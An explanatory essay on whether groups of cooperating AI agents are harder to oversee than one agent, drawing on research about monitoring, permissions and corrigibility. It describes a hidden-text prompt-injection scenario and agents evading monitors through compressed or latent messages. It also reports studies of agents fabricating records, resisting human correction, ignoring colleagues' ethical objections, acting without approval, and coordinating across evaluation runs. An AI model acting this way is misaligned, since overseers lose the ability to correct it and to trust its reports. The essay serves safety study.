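# Overseeing many cooperating AI systems compared with overseeing one

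## What changes when there are many AI systems to oversee instead of one?

Overseeing an AI system means seeing and understanding what it does, judging whether that is right, and being able to stop or correct the system in time. Most research on oversight concerns one system at a time, but companies have begun to run AI systems in groups that divide a task, exchange messages and build on one another's results. It is unclear whether such a group is easier or harder to oversee than one system doing the same work, because the overseer has more to keep track of, but each member may do less and be simpler to check.

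The AI systems discussed here are agents. An agent is an AI model, today usually a large language model, that runs in a loop of planning a step, acting through tools such as a web browser or a company database, and observing the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines agents by this loop, so it does not count a program that sends a model one prompt and returns the answer. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

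For a report to the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute asked people in insurance, finance, online marketplaces and start-ups how they use agents. They found that, as of mid-2026, organisations rarely connected agents on purpose. The main exception was programming, where commercial coding agents start other agents to work on parts of a job in parallel. The consultation was small (they thank ten people by name), and practice is changing quickly.

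### One claim, one agent, then five

Suppose a storm damages a roof, and the owner sends the insurer a form, some photographs and a builder's quote. A single agent could read the documents, look up the policy, estimate the repair cost, check for signs of fraud and propose a payment. A claims manager who wants to know why the agent proposed $8,000 opens one record, the trace, which holds the agent's inputs, its written reasoning, its tool calls and their results.

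Now the insurer splits the job among five AI agents. One agent, the orchestrator, receives the claim and assigns tasks to four subagents. One subagent extracts the facts from the documents, one reads the policy, one prices the repair and one looks for fraud. The orchestrator collects their answers and proposes the payment. The insurer could also run all five as peers, agents with no fixed authority over one another, which post their findings in a shared folder and agree on the payment among themselves.

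All five agents may be instances (running copies) of the same model, with the same weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) but different instructions. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that a developer can spread the huge cost of training over millions of instances, which is one reason they expect groups of agents to become common. Each instance still works from its own context, so the pricing agent has no access to what the policy agent has read unless something passes it on. The manager therefore has five agents to watch, even though a flaw in the shared model may appear in all of them.

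The five agents are a group because the actions of one affect another. Reid and colleagues call any channel for these effects a link. A link can be a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that one agent writes and another reads.

### What a group does to each step of oversight

To see what happened, the manager first has to check five traces instead of one, plus the communication between the agents, some of which is easy to miss. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. Another, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Reid and colleagues, who retell the case, trace the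 spread of the error to the shared file system, where someone reading only the chat would not have found it.

Splitting the work among several agents can also make it easier to monitor. If the agents pass each other forms with fixed fields (claim number, policy number, date, amount) instead of free text, the insurer can log and check each form when it is sent. A single agent's work has no such checkpoints unless its designers add them.

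When many systems contribute to an outcome, it is harder to understand how it came about. For example, the document agent might write "water damage to ceiling after storm" when the photographs show an old leak. The policy agent then finds that the policy covers storms, the pricing agent prices a ceiling, and the fraud agent finds nothing odd, since the owner never lied about the date. Every trace after the first looks reasonable, yet the insurer pays for damage that the policy excludes. This error can be traced to the document agent, but not every failure has a single source. According to Reid and colleagues, the search for a cause can fail because the records have gaps, because the decisive step is hard to identify even in complete records, or because the harm came from several individually reasonable actions, with no decisive step. Better records help with the first two problems but not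 the third. A single system's trace can also mislead, since the reasoning that a model writes down does not always match the strategy it acts on.

To judge the result, the manager has to compare it with what the principal asked for. Checking each part is not enough, because five agents can each finish the piece they received without anyone comparing the final payment with the original claim. Reid and colleagues conclude that an organisation has to test the whole group together, over many rounds, because agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. This testing takes a lot of work because the number of states a group can be in grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and testers have to repeat each run because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes.

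Intervention changes too. If the manager stops the orchestrator, the subagents may keep running unless they also receive the order to stop. If she corrects one agent, the others may carry on with the uncorrected version. In the AI Village, people repeatedly told the agents that the list did not exist, but the four still spent more than eight working hours each on the search over four days before a person ended it. Those were 2025 models, and newer ones may take correction better, but a false record in a shared folder can remain after any one agent has been corrected. Unlike a single agent, a group allows partial intervention. The insurer can take a faulty fraud agent out of service and let the other four continue.

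### How many links are there to watch?

A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, because each agent can pair with n − 1 others and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice. Five agents form 10 pairs, and fifty form 1,225, more than 120 times as many.

The formula gives the maximum number of links, so large groups may be easier to oversee than it suggests. In the orchestrator layout, each subagent is linked only to the orchestrator, so n agents have n − 1 links, which is 4 for five agents and 49 for fifty. A chain in which each agent passes its work to the next also has n − 1 links. Some of the customer-service systems that Reid and colleagues describe are simpler still. One agent routes a query to a specialist and passes on the full original text, and often only one agent is active at a time, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

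The low count holds only while the subagents have no other way to affect one another. If all fifty agents can read and write to a shared folder, the count returns to 1,225 pairs, even with no new message channels. Fewer links also do not guarantee smaller errors. In the orchestrator layout, everything runs through one agent, so a misreading there can reach every subagent. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed initial plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors from earlier stages.

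### Three different questions, and a fair comparison

People who ask whether many agents are harder to oversee than one may be asking about the same work split among several agents, more work done by more agents, or agents with different principals.

Using five agents instead of one on the roof claim splits the same work among them. After a big storm, the insurer may instead run two hundred agents on two hundred claims because there is more work to do. If those agents never affect one another, they are not a group in the sense above. Overseeing them is the same problem as overseeing one agent, repeated two hundred times, with the added danger of correlated failure, in which many agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model, instructions or surroundings. In a third case, the homeowner's agent files the claim, a builder's agent submits the quote and the insurer's agent answers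 both. These agents have different goals by design, and no single person can open all three traces. One system could hardly replace them, since few homeowners would let the insurer's agent bargain for both sides.

A fair comparison between one AI system and many gives both the same work and the same total capability, which isolates the effect of having a group. If fifty agents are harder to supervise than one but also process fifty times as many claims, the difference is mostly due to the volume of claims. Likewise, a finding that five narrow agents are safer than one broad agent reflects the power to issue payments if only the broad agent has it.

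Total capability is hard to define, but a workable standard is what the whole arrangement can get done. Two arrangements are equally capable if they can handle the same claims, at the same quality, in the same time, with the same powers over money and records. Adding up the members' abilities doesn't work, because five agents working in parallel may finish sooner than one or may get in each other's way.

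### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

In a Cooperative AI Foundation report, Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of AI agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goals.

Miscoordination is a failure to work together despite a shared goal. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it with two models trained on the driving rules of different countries. One model learned to yield to emergency vehicles by moving right, and the other by moving left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without this training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current agents. The example still shows that two competent agents can fail to coordinate even when each follows a good rule.

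They use "conflict" broadly, to mean any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. For example, it is conflict if the homeowner's agent and the insurer's agent would both gain by settling at $8,000 today, but both hold out until legal fees have used up that gain. The term does not apply to agents with completely opposed goals, because one side's gain is always the other's loss.

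Collusion is cooperation that the principals or the public do not want. The standard example is rival sellers' pricing agents keeping prices high, which they can do without communicating. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms (not language models) with no explicit channel of communication, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors, according to a study by Assad and colleagues that Reid and colleagues cite. Collusion can also occur inside one company. For example, an insurer's fraud agent might approve whatever the pricing agent produces, which is cooperation the insurer does not want.

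Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another, but greater capability could make conflict and collusion worse. This forecast is plausible. They think agents are most likely to share goals when one principal deploys them all. An insurer with five agents of its own may therefore see many misunderstandings among them fade with the next generation of models, while better models give the homeowner's agent and the insurer's agent more ways to outmanoeuvre each other.

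### Who can reach which agents?

How much an overseer can do about any of this depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers, based on the least governance that any two agents in an interaction share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. The insurer sets the goals and permissions of its five claims agents, owns the channels between them, and can log everything, test the agents together and stop any of them. Its staff may still lack the time to read what the agents produce. An organisation can also wrongly believe it is in this tier. Once a customer fills in the claim form with an AI browser, the system includes an agent that the insurer does not govern.

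Under federated governance, several organisations, or departments of one organisation, run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. The insurer and a network of builders might do so on a common platform. The insurer can still fully oversee and control its own agents, but it sees only what the agreement provides for of the builders' agents, perhaps a shared log, and cannot open their instructions or reasoning. It also cannot undo on its own what has already passed between its agents and the builders'. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000, notices during the negotiation that the limit should have been $10,000, and lowers it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process, which moves at human speed.

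In open environments such as the public internet, no one has authority over all the agents. An overseer may not know whose agent its own is dealing with, what the other agent's goals are, or whether it is an agent at all. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only around 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. An insurer whose agent works in such an environment can still monitor that agent, limit what it may do and shut it down. But the insurer has no authority over the agents its own agent deals with, and one that cheats may return the next day under another name.

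## Why might many limited systems be easier to oversee than one powerful system?

The case for many limited systems is older than today's agents and comes from debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Many participants pictured AGI as one system with one set of goals. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, and Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, asked what would change if many systems did the work together.

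In Drexler's model, Comprehensive AI Services, developers build separate systems for jobs such as translation, planning and engineering design, and combine them as a task requires, so no single system needs every ability. Ngo's collective consists of AI systems that are each generally intelligent, may be copies of one original, and cooperate roughly as people do. He compared it with a single AGI that could do as much intellectual work as the whole collective.

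Current groups of agents combine features of both arrangements. An insurer's five claims agents may all run on one general model, like the copies in Ngo's collective, but have narrow jobs, like Drexler's services. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo called Drexler's ideas important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions.

### One market report, two arrangements

Suppose a maker of home batteries wants to send its dealers a report on the Spanish market. It could give the whole job to a single agent with access to the web, the company's sales and spending records, and its email account.

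The company could also divide the same permissions among four agents. A researcher reads the web but cannot open the company's records. An analyst queries the records but has no internet connection. A writer receives the researcher's notes and the analyst's table and has no tools. A mailing agent can only send the finished report to addresses on the dealer list.

| | One agent with all permissions | Four agents with separate permissions |
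|---|---|---|
| What the overseer can inspect | One trace with every search, query, draft and email in order | Four traces, plus the notes, the table and the draft at each handover |
| Which single actions she can block | Any search, query or email | Any search, query or email |
| Which flows of information she can block | Emails leaving the company, but not the mixing of web text and company records inside the agent | Notes on their way to the writer, the table on its way to the writer, and the draft on its way to the mailing agent |
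| What happens if she stops an agent | All work on the report stops | The other three can continue with the material they have |

Suppose a web page contains hidden text instructing AI systems to email customer data to an outside address. The single agent reads the text and has access to both the data and an email account, so the data are safe only if the agent ignores the text or someone stops the email. In the four-agent arrangement, the researcher reads the instruction but has no customer data. It may copy the instruction into its notes, but the writer cannot send email and the mailing agent cannot email outside addresses. Customer data could still leak through the report if the analyst put them in its table, but the overseer can check for that when the table reaches the writer.

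The company could get part of this protection with one agent by granting permissions one at a time, for example by cutting off web access before giving access to the records. But the agent would still have the hidden text in its context when it read the records and when it later gained access to email. Most of the protection comes from giving each agent its own context.

### Narrow tasks and permissions

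Drexler accepted that people may never understand much of what happens inside a trained neural network, but argued that they can still learn a lot from what goes into each system and what comes out. A system cannot pass on information it does not have, whatever code it uses to communicate. It may infer things that nobody told it, but only within limits. His example is that no system could reconstruct a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics that includes no language.

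He also proposed watching which services a system calls on. A system that organises food production has good reason to use services for food preparation and delivery, but a call to one that synthesises neurotoxins should trigger a warning, even if nobody can read the system's internal calculations. Such warnings are more informative when each system has a narrow job. Querying customer records is routine for an agent that writes the whole market report, but would be a clear sign of trouble if the researcher did it.

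Developers have built general language models and given them narrow jobs, which weakens one part of Drexler's argument. He expected systems to reliably lack abilities far from their tasks, as a vision system lacks theorem-proving, and he expected the pressure for efficiency to remove whatever a task did not need. The researcher in the example can probably write code or a convincing fraudulent email, whatever its instructions are. It is limited by the information and tools it can reach. Ordinary software outside the model enforces those limits, and a forgotten shared folder can give the system access it was not meant to have.

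Separate permissions also have a drawback: splitting a task can hide a pattern that would be visible in a single record. Suppose the researcher finds a widely quoted forecast that Spanish demand will double, and notes it as independent evidence. The analyst, working in the spending records, passes over a payment to the consultancy that wrote the forecast. Neither trace looks odd. A single agent that had read both, or a person reading its trace, might have noticed that the company had paid for its own evidence. The overseer can search all four traces together, but she has to know what to look for, and reading everything would lose some of the effort saved by dividing the task. Someone could also exploit this weakness deliberately by splitting a harmful job into harmless-looking requests to different agents.

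Drexler answered worries about complexity by arguing that a complicated task has parts whoever performs it, and that a single opaque system reproduces those parts internally but hides how they fit together. This argument is strong against one large neural network but weaker against a current agent, whose trace lists its searches, queries and drafts in order. He also warned that connected services might together develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and said that avoiding this needed more study.

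### Replacing a faulty member

If developers build a system from separate parts, they can test each part by itself and reuse those that work. Drexler thought such tests would be easier to interpret, because a part with a bounded job has less reason to deceive its testers than an agent with broad goals of its own. In the market report, the company can test the analyst on sales tables with known answers. If the analyst miscalculates growth rates, the company can change that agent's instructions or run it on another model without changing the other three agents.

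This works less well when the fault is in weights that all four agents share, since a new instance of the same model has the same fault. Switching to a different model avoids that problem, but the other agents may depend on the old one's conventions, such as how it labelled its tables.

Retraining a group is harder still. Ngo counted this in favour of the single system, which developers can train on a new objective the same way they trained it on the old one. With a group, they have to work out how much each member contributed to a shared result. He took an example from Sunehag and colleagues (2017), in which one agent starts to learn a new skill and disrupts the others' work. Suppose the company trains all four agents on the dealers' ratings of the report. The analyst begins to give ranges instead of single figures, which is an improvement, but the writer misreads them. The ratings fall,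 and the analyst learns to stop giving ranges.

Training agents together can also create incentives that the designer of the reward did not foresee, as Ngo argued in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*. Agents in a group may learn skills that have little to do with the task but help them compete or cooperate with one another. He compared this with human evolution, which selected only for genetic fitness but produced language because language was indirectly useful, whereas OpenAI trained its 2020 model GPT-3 directly to produce text. Agents could learn deception or a desire for power in the same indirect way, and later training on real tasks might not remove them. He also listed a possible benefit, that group training allows new safety techniques such as teaching agents the norms of a group. He said that he did not believe all eight claims as stated.

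The objection applies to agents that developers train together, but it is much weaker when a company gives four instances of a finished model different instructions.

Ngo expected a collective to be less goal-directed than an equally capable single AGI because its members' goals may conflict, although competition among them could also lead the whole group to behave dangerously. In a reply to the essay, Wei Dai argued that being less goal-directed does not by itself make an AGI safer, since he thought most kinds of AGI were probably unsafe. Ngo thought the danger would depend mainly on how developers train the individual members, and that for any given training method it was much less clear whether to prefer a collective or a single AGI.

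### Making a group weaker

Another possible advantage, according to Ngo, is that people can deploy a collective in more constrained ways, by running only some of its members or cutting the links between them. Removing part of a neural network without retraining the rest is much harder.

An overseer could vary how many systems work together so that no group has both great ability and wide access. For example, a large group could work out the physics of a new power source with no connection to the outside world. A few of its members could then run a power station, which requires constant access to equipment but less combined intelligence.

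However, those few members may retain knowledge from the large group. If the large group had planned a weakness in the station's design, the members left in charge could know how to exploit it. The overseer could use copies made before the design work began, but those copies would also lack the work's useful results. Even without that knowledge, a small group may be dangerous if each member is highly capable.

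A group is also as easy to enlarge as to shrink. In *Eight claims*, Ngo expected strong incentives to copy a trained AGI many times and connect the copies so that they could share knowledge. Being able to adjust a group's size is therefore useful to overseers who will accept less output, and many will not. Developers have a rougher version of this control over a single system, since they can limit how long it reasons before it answers.

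### Messages that people can read

Ngo hoped that a collective would be easier to understand because its members would have to exchange information in a standardised language, whereas the parts of a single AGI might develop specialised ways of communicating. Human language conveys only a small part of what the speaker is thinking, but people could let AI systems exchange data at any rate. Ngo suggested that lowering the rate might make a group easier to interpret.

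Donald Hobson, in a comment on the essay, thought that limiting how much agents can communicate could help or backfire. If agents have one bit of vital information and gigabytes of slightly useful information, a one-bit limit lets the overseer see what is vital. But a tight limit also encourages agents to compress their messages. The researcher might shorten "demand up 12%, weak source" to "D12W", and then shorten it further. Perfectly compressed data look like random noise to anyone who cannot unpack them, because any remaining pattern could be used to compress them further.

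The contrast with a single system is also smaller than it was in 2020, because current agents write out their reasoning. That reasoning can mislead, but when two agents communicate only through text, the text contains everything one learns from the other, so the overseer has the complete message, even if she misunderstands it.

### Are the messages between current agents still readable?

AI agents mostly communicate with each other in natural language, according to researchers who describe common practice, although none of them counts deployed systems. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) describes natural language as the main medium between agents but argues that it conveys internal state poorly. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, a survey of work up to mid-July 2026, still treats text as the standard and notes that the messages also serve as an audit log.

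However, the survey also reviews 18 methods in which models pass each other internal state instead of some or all of the text. A language model calculates with long lists of numbers, then picks a token, which is a word or part of a word. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. The list of numbers behind that choice might contain 4,096 entries of 32 bits each, or 131,072 bits, nearly 8,000 times as much. The ratio exaggerates the loss, since many of those bits may hold nothing useful and a message usually has many tokens. Still, the numbers can represent alternatives and degrees of uncertainty that are lost when the model picks a token.

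Many of these methods pass on the KV cache, the intermediate results that a model stores for text it has already processed. The receiving model can then continue as if it had read the text itself. *KVMARK* (2026) cites consistent gains in accuracy over sending text on tests of mathematics, common sense and coding, without extra training. These gains give developers a practical reason to give up readable messages.

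Switching from text to shared internal state is easiest when all the agents are instances of one model. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains that copies can share a cache directly, while different models generally need a conversion step. The methods also require access to a model's internals, so a company that rents a model over the internet usually cannot add such a channel itself, though the model's developer could. Liu recommends text wherever people need to oversee the exchange or agents from several organisations must work together, and describes a growing preference for internal state in intermediate steps. In the market report, the overseer most needs to read those intermediate steps, the notes and the table.

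Agents that keep using text can also drift from its ordinary meaning. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes work by Lee, Cho and Kiela, who took agents trained on human language and then rewarded them only for success at a task. The agents' messages remained useful to them but drifted from ordinary language unless the researchers constrained grammar and meaning. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) cites a related case in which OpenAI's o3 consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its written reasoning. The paper proposes testing whether agents apply a term to the same events, and letting them rely only on terms that pass. This method cut disagreement by 51% among fine-tuned language models. But agents can agree on a meaning that people do not share, so an overseer would have to take the same test.

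If agents stop using readable messages, Ngo's argument from a common language fails, and much of the benefit of checking work at each handover is lost. The overseer of the market report could no longer check the notes for planted instructions or trace a wrong figure back through them. Replacing a member would also be harder, because the new one would have to interpret the same internal state.

The arguments from permissions and group size depend much less on readability. An analyst with no internet connection cannot send data to an outside address, even in code, and the overseer can shut down half a group without understanding what its members tell one another. She may also recover some information from an unreadable channel. Drexler suggested training another model to look for a particular kind of content in it, such as customer data, but only for cases where the system is not trying to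 hide what it represents.

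## Does a group of well-behaved agents behave well?

A group of agents can cause harm even if each one behaves well when tested alone, because harmless actions can combine into a harmful one. For example, one hospital agent might publish patients' ages and postcodes by admission number, while another publishes diagnoses by admission number. Neither list alone reveals anyone's illness, but a neighbour who knows a patient's age and postcode can often find the diagnosis by matching admission numbers. Some properties do carry over from individual agents to the group. If no agent can send email outside the company, the group can't either, because one of its members would have to send it.

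Joining a group also changes what each agent sees. An agent may carry out one piece of a request that it would refuse as a whole, as can happen when someone splits a harmful job into harmless-looking requests. Testing the agent alone provides little evidence about this, because the test puts it in a different situation from the one it will work in.

### A consultancy and a software team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of agents that shared a goal, using the same model and the same 12 tasks for both.

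In ten of the tasks, an AI consultancy wrote a business proposal for a client. The researchers based each task on a major enforcement action by a different US federal agency, such as the case against Volkswagen for cheating on emissions tests. The client wanted higher profits or lower costs, and conduct like that in the original case would help achieve this. The team consisted of managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another, and a communication director who wrote the final proposal. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single agent the same list of roles and told it to simulate a discussion among them before writing.

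Language models graded the proposals, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 1. The business score covered six criteria, including innovation, cost savings and practicality. The ethics score covered eight criteria adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, such as non-discrimination and personal freedom. A low ethics score therefore means a proposal departed from the developer's own standard for the model.

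The other two tasks went to a software team. A project manager divided the work among coding agents, which approved one another's code. In one task, the team built a news recommender. Its business score depended on total views and its ethics score on how little misinformation it recommended, and the researchers had given false articles more views on average. In the other, the team built a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so the system could save money by missing cases.

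With Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, the teams on average scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. The gap was large in the loan task, where a bank asked for a strategy to target its most profitable customers. It explained that these were often lower-income households and certain minority communities, who extended their loans, refinanced and paid late fees. The single agent refused and proposed fairer loans and financial education instead. According to a summary by Shen and colleagues, it scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. One team proposal was to find postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and offer loans with 18-month refinancing cycles. Some of the team's agents had raised ethical concerns, which led to a section on how to document a business justification in case regulators asked.

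Single agents refused more often than teams, and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score, but this explains only about 22% of the ethics gap. Among proposals that engaged with the request, single agents still scored 2.27 points higher on the original scale of 1 to 7. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, also gave single agents higher ethics scores, averaging 0.72 compared with 0.38 for teams. The raters were crowdworkers rather than ethicists, and their ratings agreed only moderately with the models' grades.

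The business scores are harder to interpret. The single agent scored 0.1 on the loan task because it would not write the plan the bank wanted, so the score doesn't show whether it could have written one. The "more effective" and "less ethical" findings therefore partly overlap.

### What happened to the objections

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that splitting up the work narrowed what each agent considered. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned to web searches or financial projections just did their part. No agent kept track of the overall aim, and the agents tended to drop any constraint that was missing from their own instructions. The same happened in the software team. A single agent building the news recommender combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in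 capital letters, in 30 of 50 runs, while the team relied on a language model's predictions alone in 37 of 50.

Some agents in the consultancy objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped including them. The director, who assembled the proposal from what colleagues sent, therefore heard mostly from agents that had gone along with the plan. Other agents noticed a problem but added a caveat instead of rejecting the idea. The researchers attribute this to training that makes models helpful, even to one another. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague approved it, although it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

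These explanations are plausible, but reading transcripts cannot establish how much each cause contributed.

### How general is the result?

The layout of the team made little difference. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, arranged hierarchically, flat, around a hub or at random. The researchers deliberately created conflict within the groups by instructing some agents to ignore ethics, and ethics scores depended mainly on how many agents had those instructions. Changing the team's layout is therefore unlikely to solve the problem for an overseer.

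The choice of model mattered much more. With Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had tested for safety as an agent, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. The teams' business advantage nearly disappeared too. In the news task, single agents and teams both improved by about 0.21, so the gap between them stayed at 0.14. Better training of the individual model can close the gap, but here it did so only in some tasks.

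OpenAI's models showed different results. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, so the gap was small. GPT-5-mini did worse on business in a team than alone, partly because the agents often failed to format their emails correctly. Since OpenAI did not train these models on Anthropic's constitution, the researchers also graded them against OpenAI's published rules and found differences in only some scenarios.

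The study shows that a group can behave worse than its members would alone, but not that groups usually do. Its tasks deliberately put profit and ethics in conflict, and all the models it tested are now old.

It is also stronger evidence about behaviour than about oversight, because no person supervised the agents. The clearest lesson for an overseer is that, as Shen and colleagues write, "single-agent safety results do not certify multi-agent deployments". This supports the advice of Reid and colleagues to test the whole group together.

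A second, less direct lesson is that objections may be harder to notice in a team. When a single agent refuses a request, whoever made the request finds out immediately, but a team's client may receive a finished proposal while the objection stays in internal emails. An overseer could search those emails for objections or for agents that suddenly stop receiving messages. Shen and colleagues did not test whether people would notice these signs in time.

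### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

If agents can ignore each other's objections, they might also ignore a person's. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it accepts correction, including being shut down. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proved that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even when each agent is corrigible on its own.

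They extended a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which an agent can act immediately, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Switching off is worth 0. Acting may do good or harm, and the person knows its true value, but the agent can only estimate it. If she always approves good actions and blocks bad ones, the agent loses nothing by waiting. If she makes mistakes, she may block a good action, so an agent that is confident enough in its action will go ahead without her.

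In the model, the person approves an action of value u with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1), where β measures how error-prone she is. At β = 1, she approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time. If the agent's estimate of u follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent is corrigible as long as μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). When σ and β are both 1, the upper limit is 0.5.

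Suppose two agents each expect their own action to be worth 0.4, which is below the limit for acting without approval, so each would wait if it were alone. Suppose also that the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than their sum. An agent that expects the other to act then values its own action at 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, which is above the limit, so it acts without approval. If both agents act, neither would do better by waiting.

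In a second example, one manager oversees two agents that each control an advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the total value is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If the other campaign is off, an agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits.

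But if the second agent launches, the first has a reason to launch too, because the manager might otherwise run only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The first agent expects −0.10 from launching and −0.18 from waiting, so it launches. If the first launches, the second expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it also launches. Both launching is the only stable outcome in which each agent makes a definite choice. Neither agent is selfish, since both receive the same payoff as the manager, but they disagree about which campaign is good.

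The proof assumes a single overseer and agents that choose simultaneously, cannot communicate and do not revise their beliefs. Any number of corrigible agents stay corrigible together if the values of their actions add up, but Agrawal and colleagues report that the failure appears under many other ways of combining values. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) studied an earlier case with an adversary in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*. They worked out what a defending agent must believe about the game and the person's rationality to remain corrigible.

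How much this matters in practice depends on whether agents can act without permission. In both examples the agents were already close to the limit on their own, and the model lets them override the person. If an insurer's payment software rejects any payment that a manager has not approved, two agents that would rather not wait still have to. The result is a reason to enforce approval outside the agents instead of relying on their willingness to ask.

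### General ability in a network of limited agents

A group may also have abilities that none of its members has. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that together can do what people do, though no single agent can. In their example, one agent can find company filings, another can extract figures and another can run code, and together they produce a financial analysis that none could produce alone. A network that could combine skills like this in enough fields would be generally intelligent.

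The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, give an economic reason to expect this. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will use many cheaper, specialised agents, and common communication standards will make these easier to connect. Drexler imagined developers combining narrow services deliberately. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about a network that becomes generally capable without anyone planning it. Single agents have become much more capable since they wrote, so it is less certain that a network would become generally capable before a single agent does.

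A developer can test a single system before releasing it, but nobody releases a network as a whole. A network's abilities might grow gradually, or jump when someone introduces an orchestrator that is better at assigning tasks. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect that there may be no clear moment when new abilities arrive, and propose several signs to watch for.

The main one is a network that routinely solves problems no member can solve alone, across many fields. A company could test for this among its own agents by giving the same tasks to the group and to each member, much as Shen and colleagues compared teams with single agents. Each member would need all the group's tools, or the company might mistake a lack of access for a lack of ability. Nobody can run this test on the open internet, because nobody controls all the agents there.

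They also suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the most capable combinations of agents can do. Ten agents can form 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 different groups of two or more, and fifty can form about a million billion, so testers would have to concentrate on groups that actually form. They also propose tracking the rate at which new collaborations produce "qualitatively new" abilities, which is hard to measure until someone defines "qualitatively new".

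The easiest sign to measure is a lasting cluster of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information, which Tomašev and colleagues call an "intelligence core". Finding one requires only a record of how much each agent sends to which others, so the messages don't need to be readable. But an ordinary payroll system might show the same pattern, so Tomašev and colleagues would also look for sudden jumps in problem-solving, especially if the agents are accumulating resources and coordinating more closely.

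Even traffic records can mislead. People and agents can copy, delete and restart agents, so the same cluster may reappear under different names. Some links may also be missing from the records. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a 2026 case in which instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across evaluation runs through public code repositories. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed alarm threshold, so they recommend keeping the thresholds hidden and changing them.

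Tomašev and colleagues give no numerical thresholds for the signs and do not test them on real networks. A company with good logs could begin measuring most of the signs today. In an open network, only traffic patterns seem measurable, and only by whoever runs the infrastructure. They still think a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because its interactions take place in the open, where people can regulate them.

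### When can a group be treated as one agent?

A capable network would be more worrying if it also pursued a goal of its own. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a test for this in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a group as one agent if assuming that it pursues a goal lets us correctly predict its behaviour, including how it responds when someone changes its circumstances. The goal must favour some outcomes over others, because a goal that every outcome satisfies equally would fit any system and predict nothing.

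Agents that share a goal do not always count as one agent. Suppose two agents each receive 2 points if both choose B, 1 point if both choose A, and nothing if they choose differently. If both are choosing A, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent making both choices would pick B. Whether the pair counts as one agent also depends on how its members reason. If one agent chooses first and expects the other to match its choice, it will choose B.

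The members of a group also don't need to have the same goal for the group to act as one agent. In actor-critic, a common design for learning systems, one part is trained only to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the other only to pick the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but together they behave like a single agent that does.

Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how well a group can be modeled as one agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, whose votes determined how much each country polluted. They then changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new pollution levels as if each country were one agent. With median voting, the error was 88.6% smaller than if they had predicted no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 9.3% larger than if they had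 predicted no change. How closely a country resembled a single agent therefore depended on how it combined its citizens' votes.

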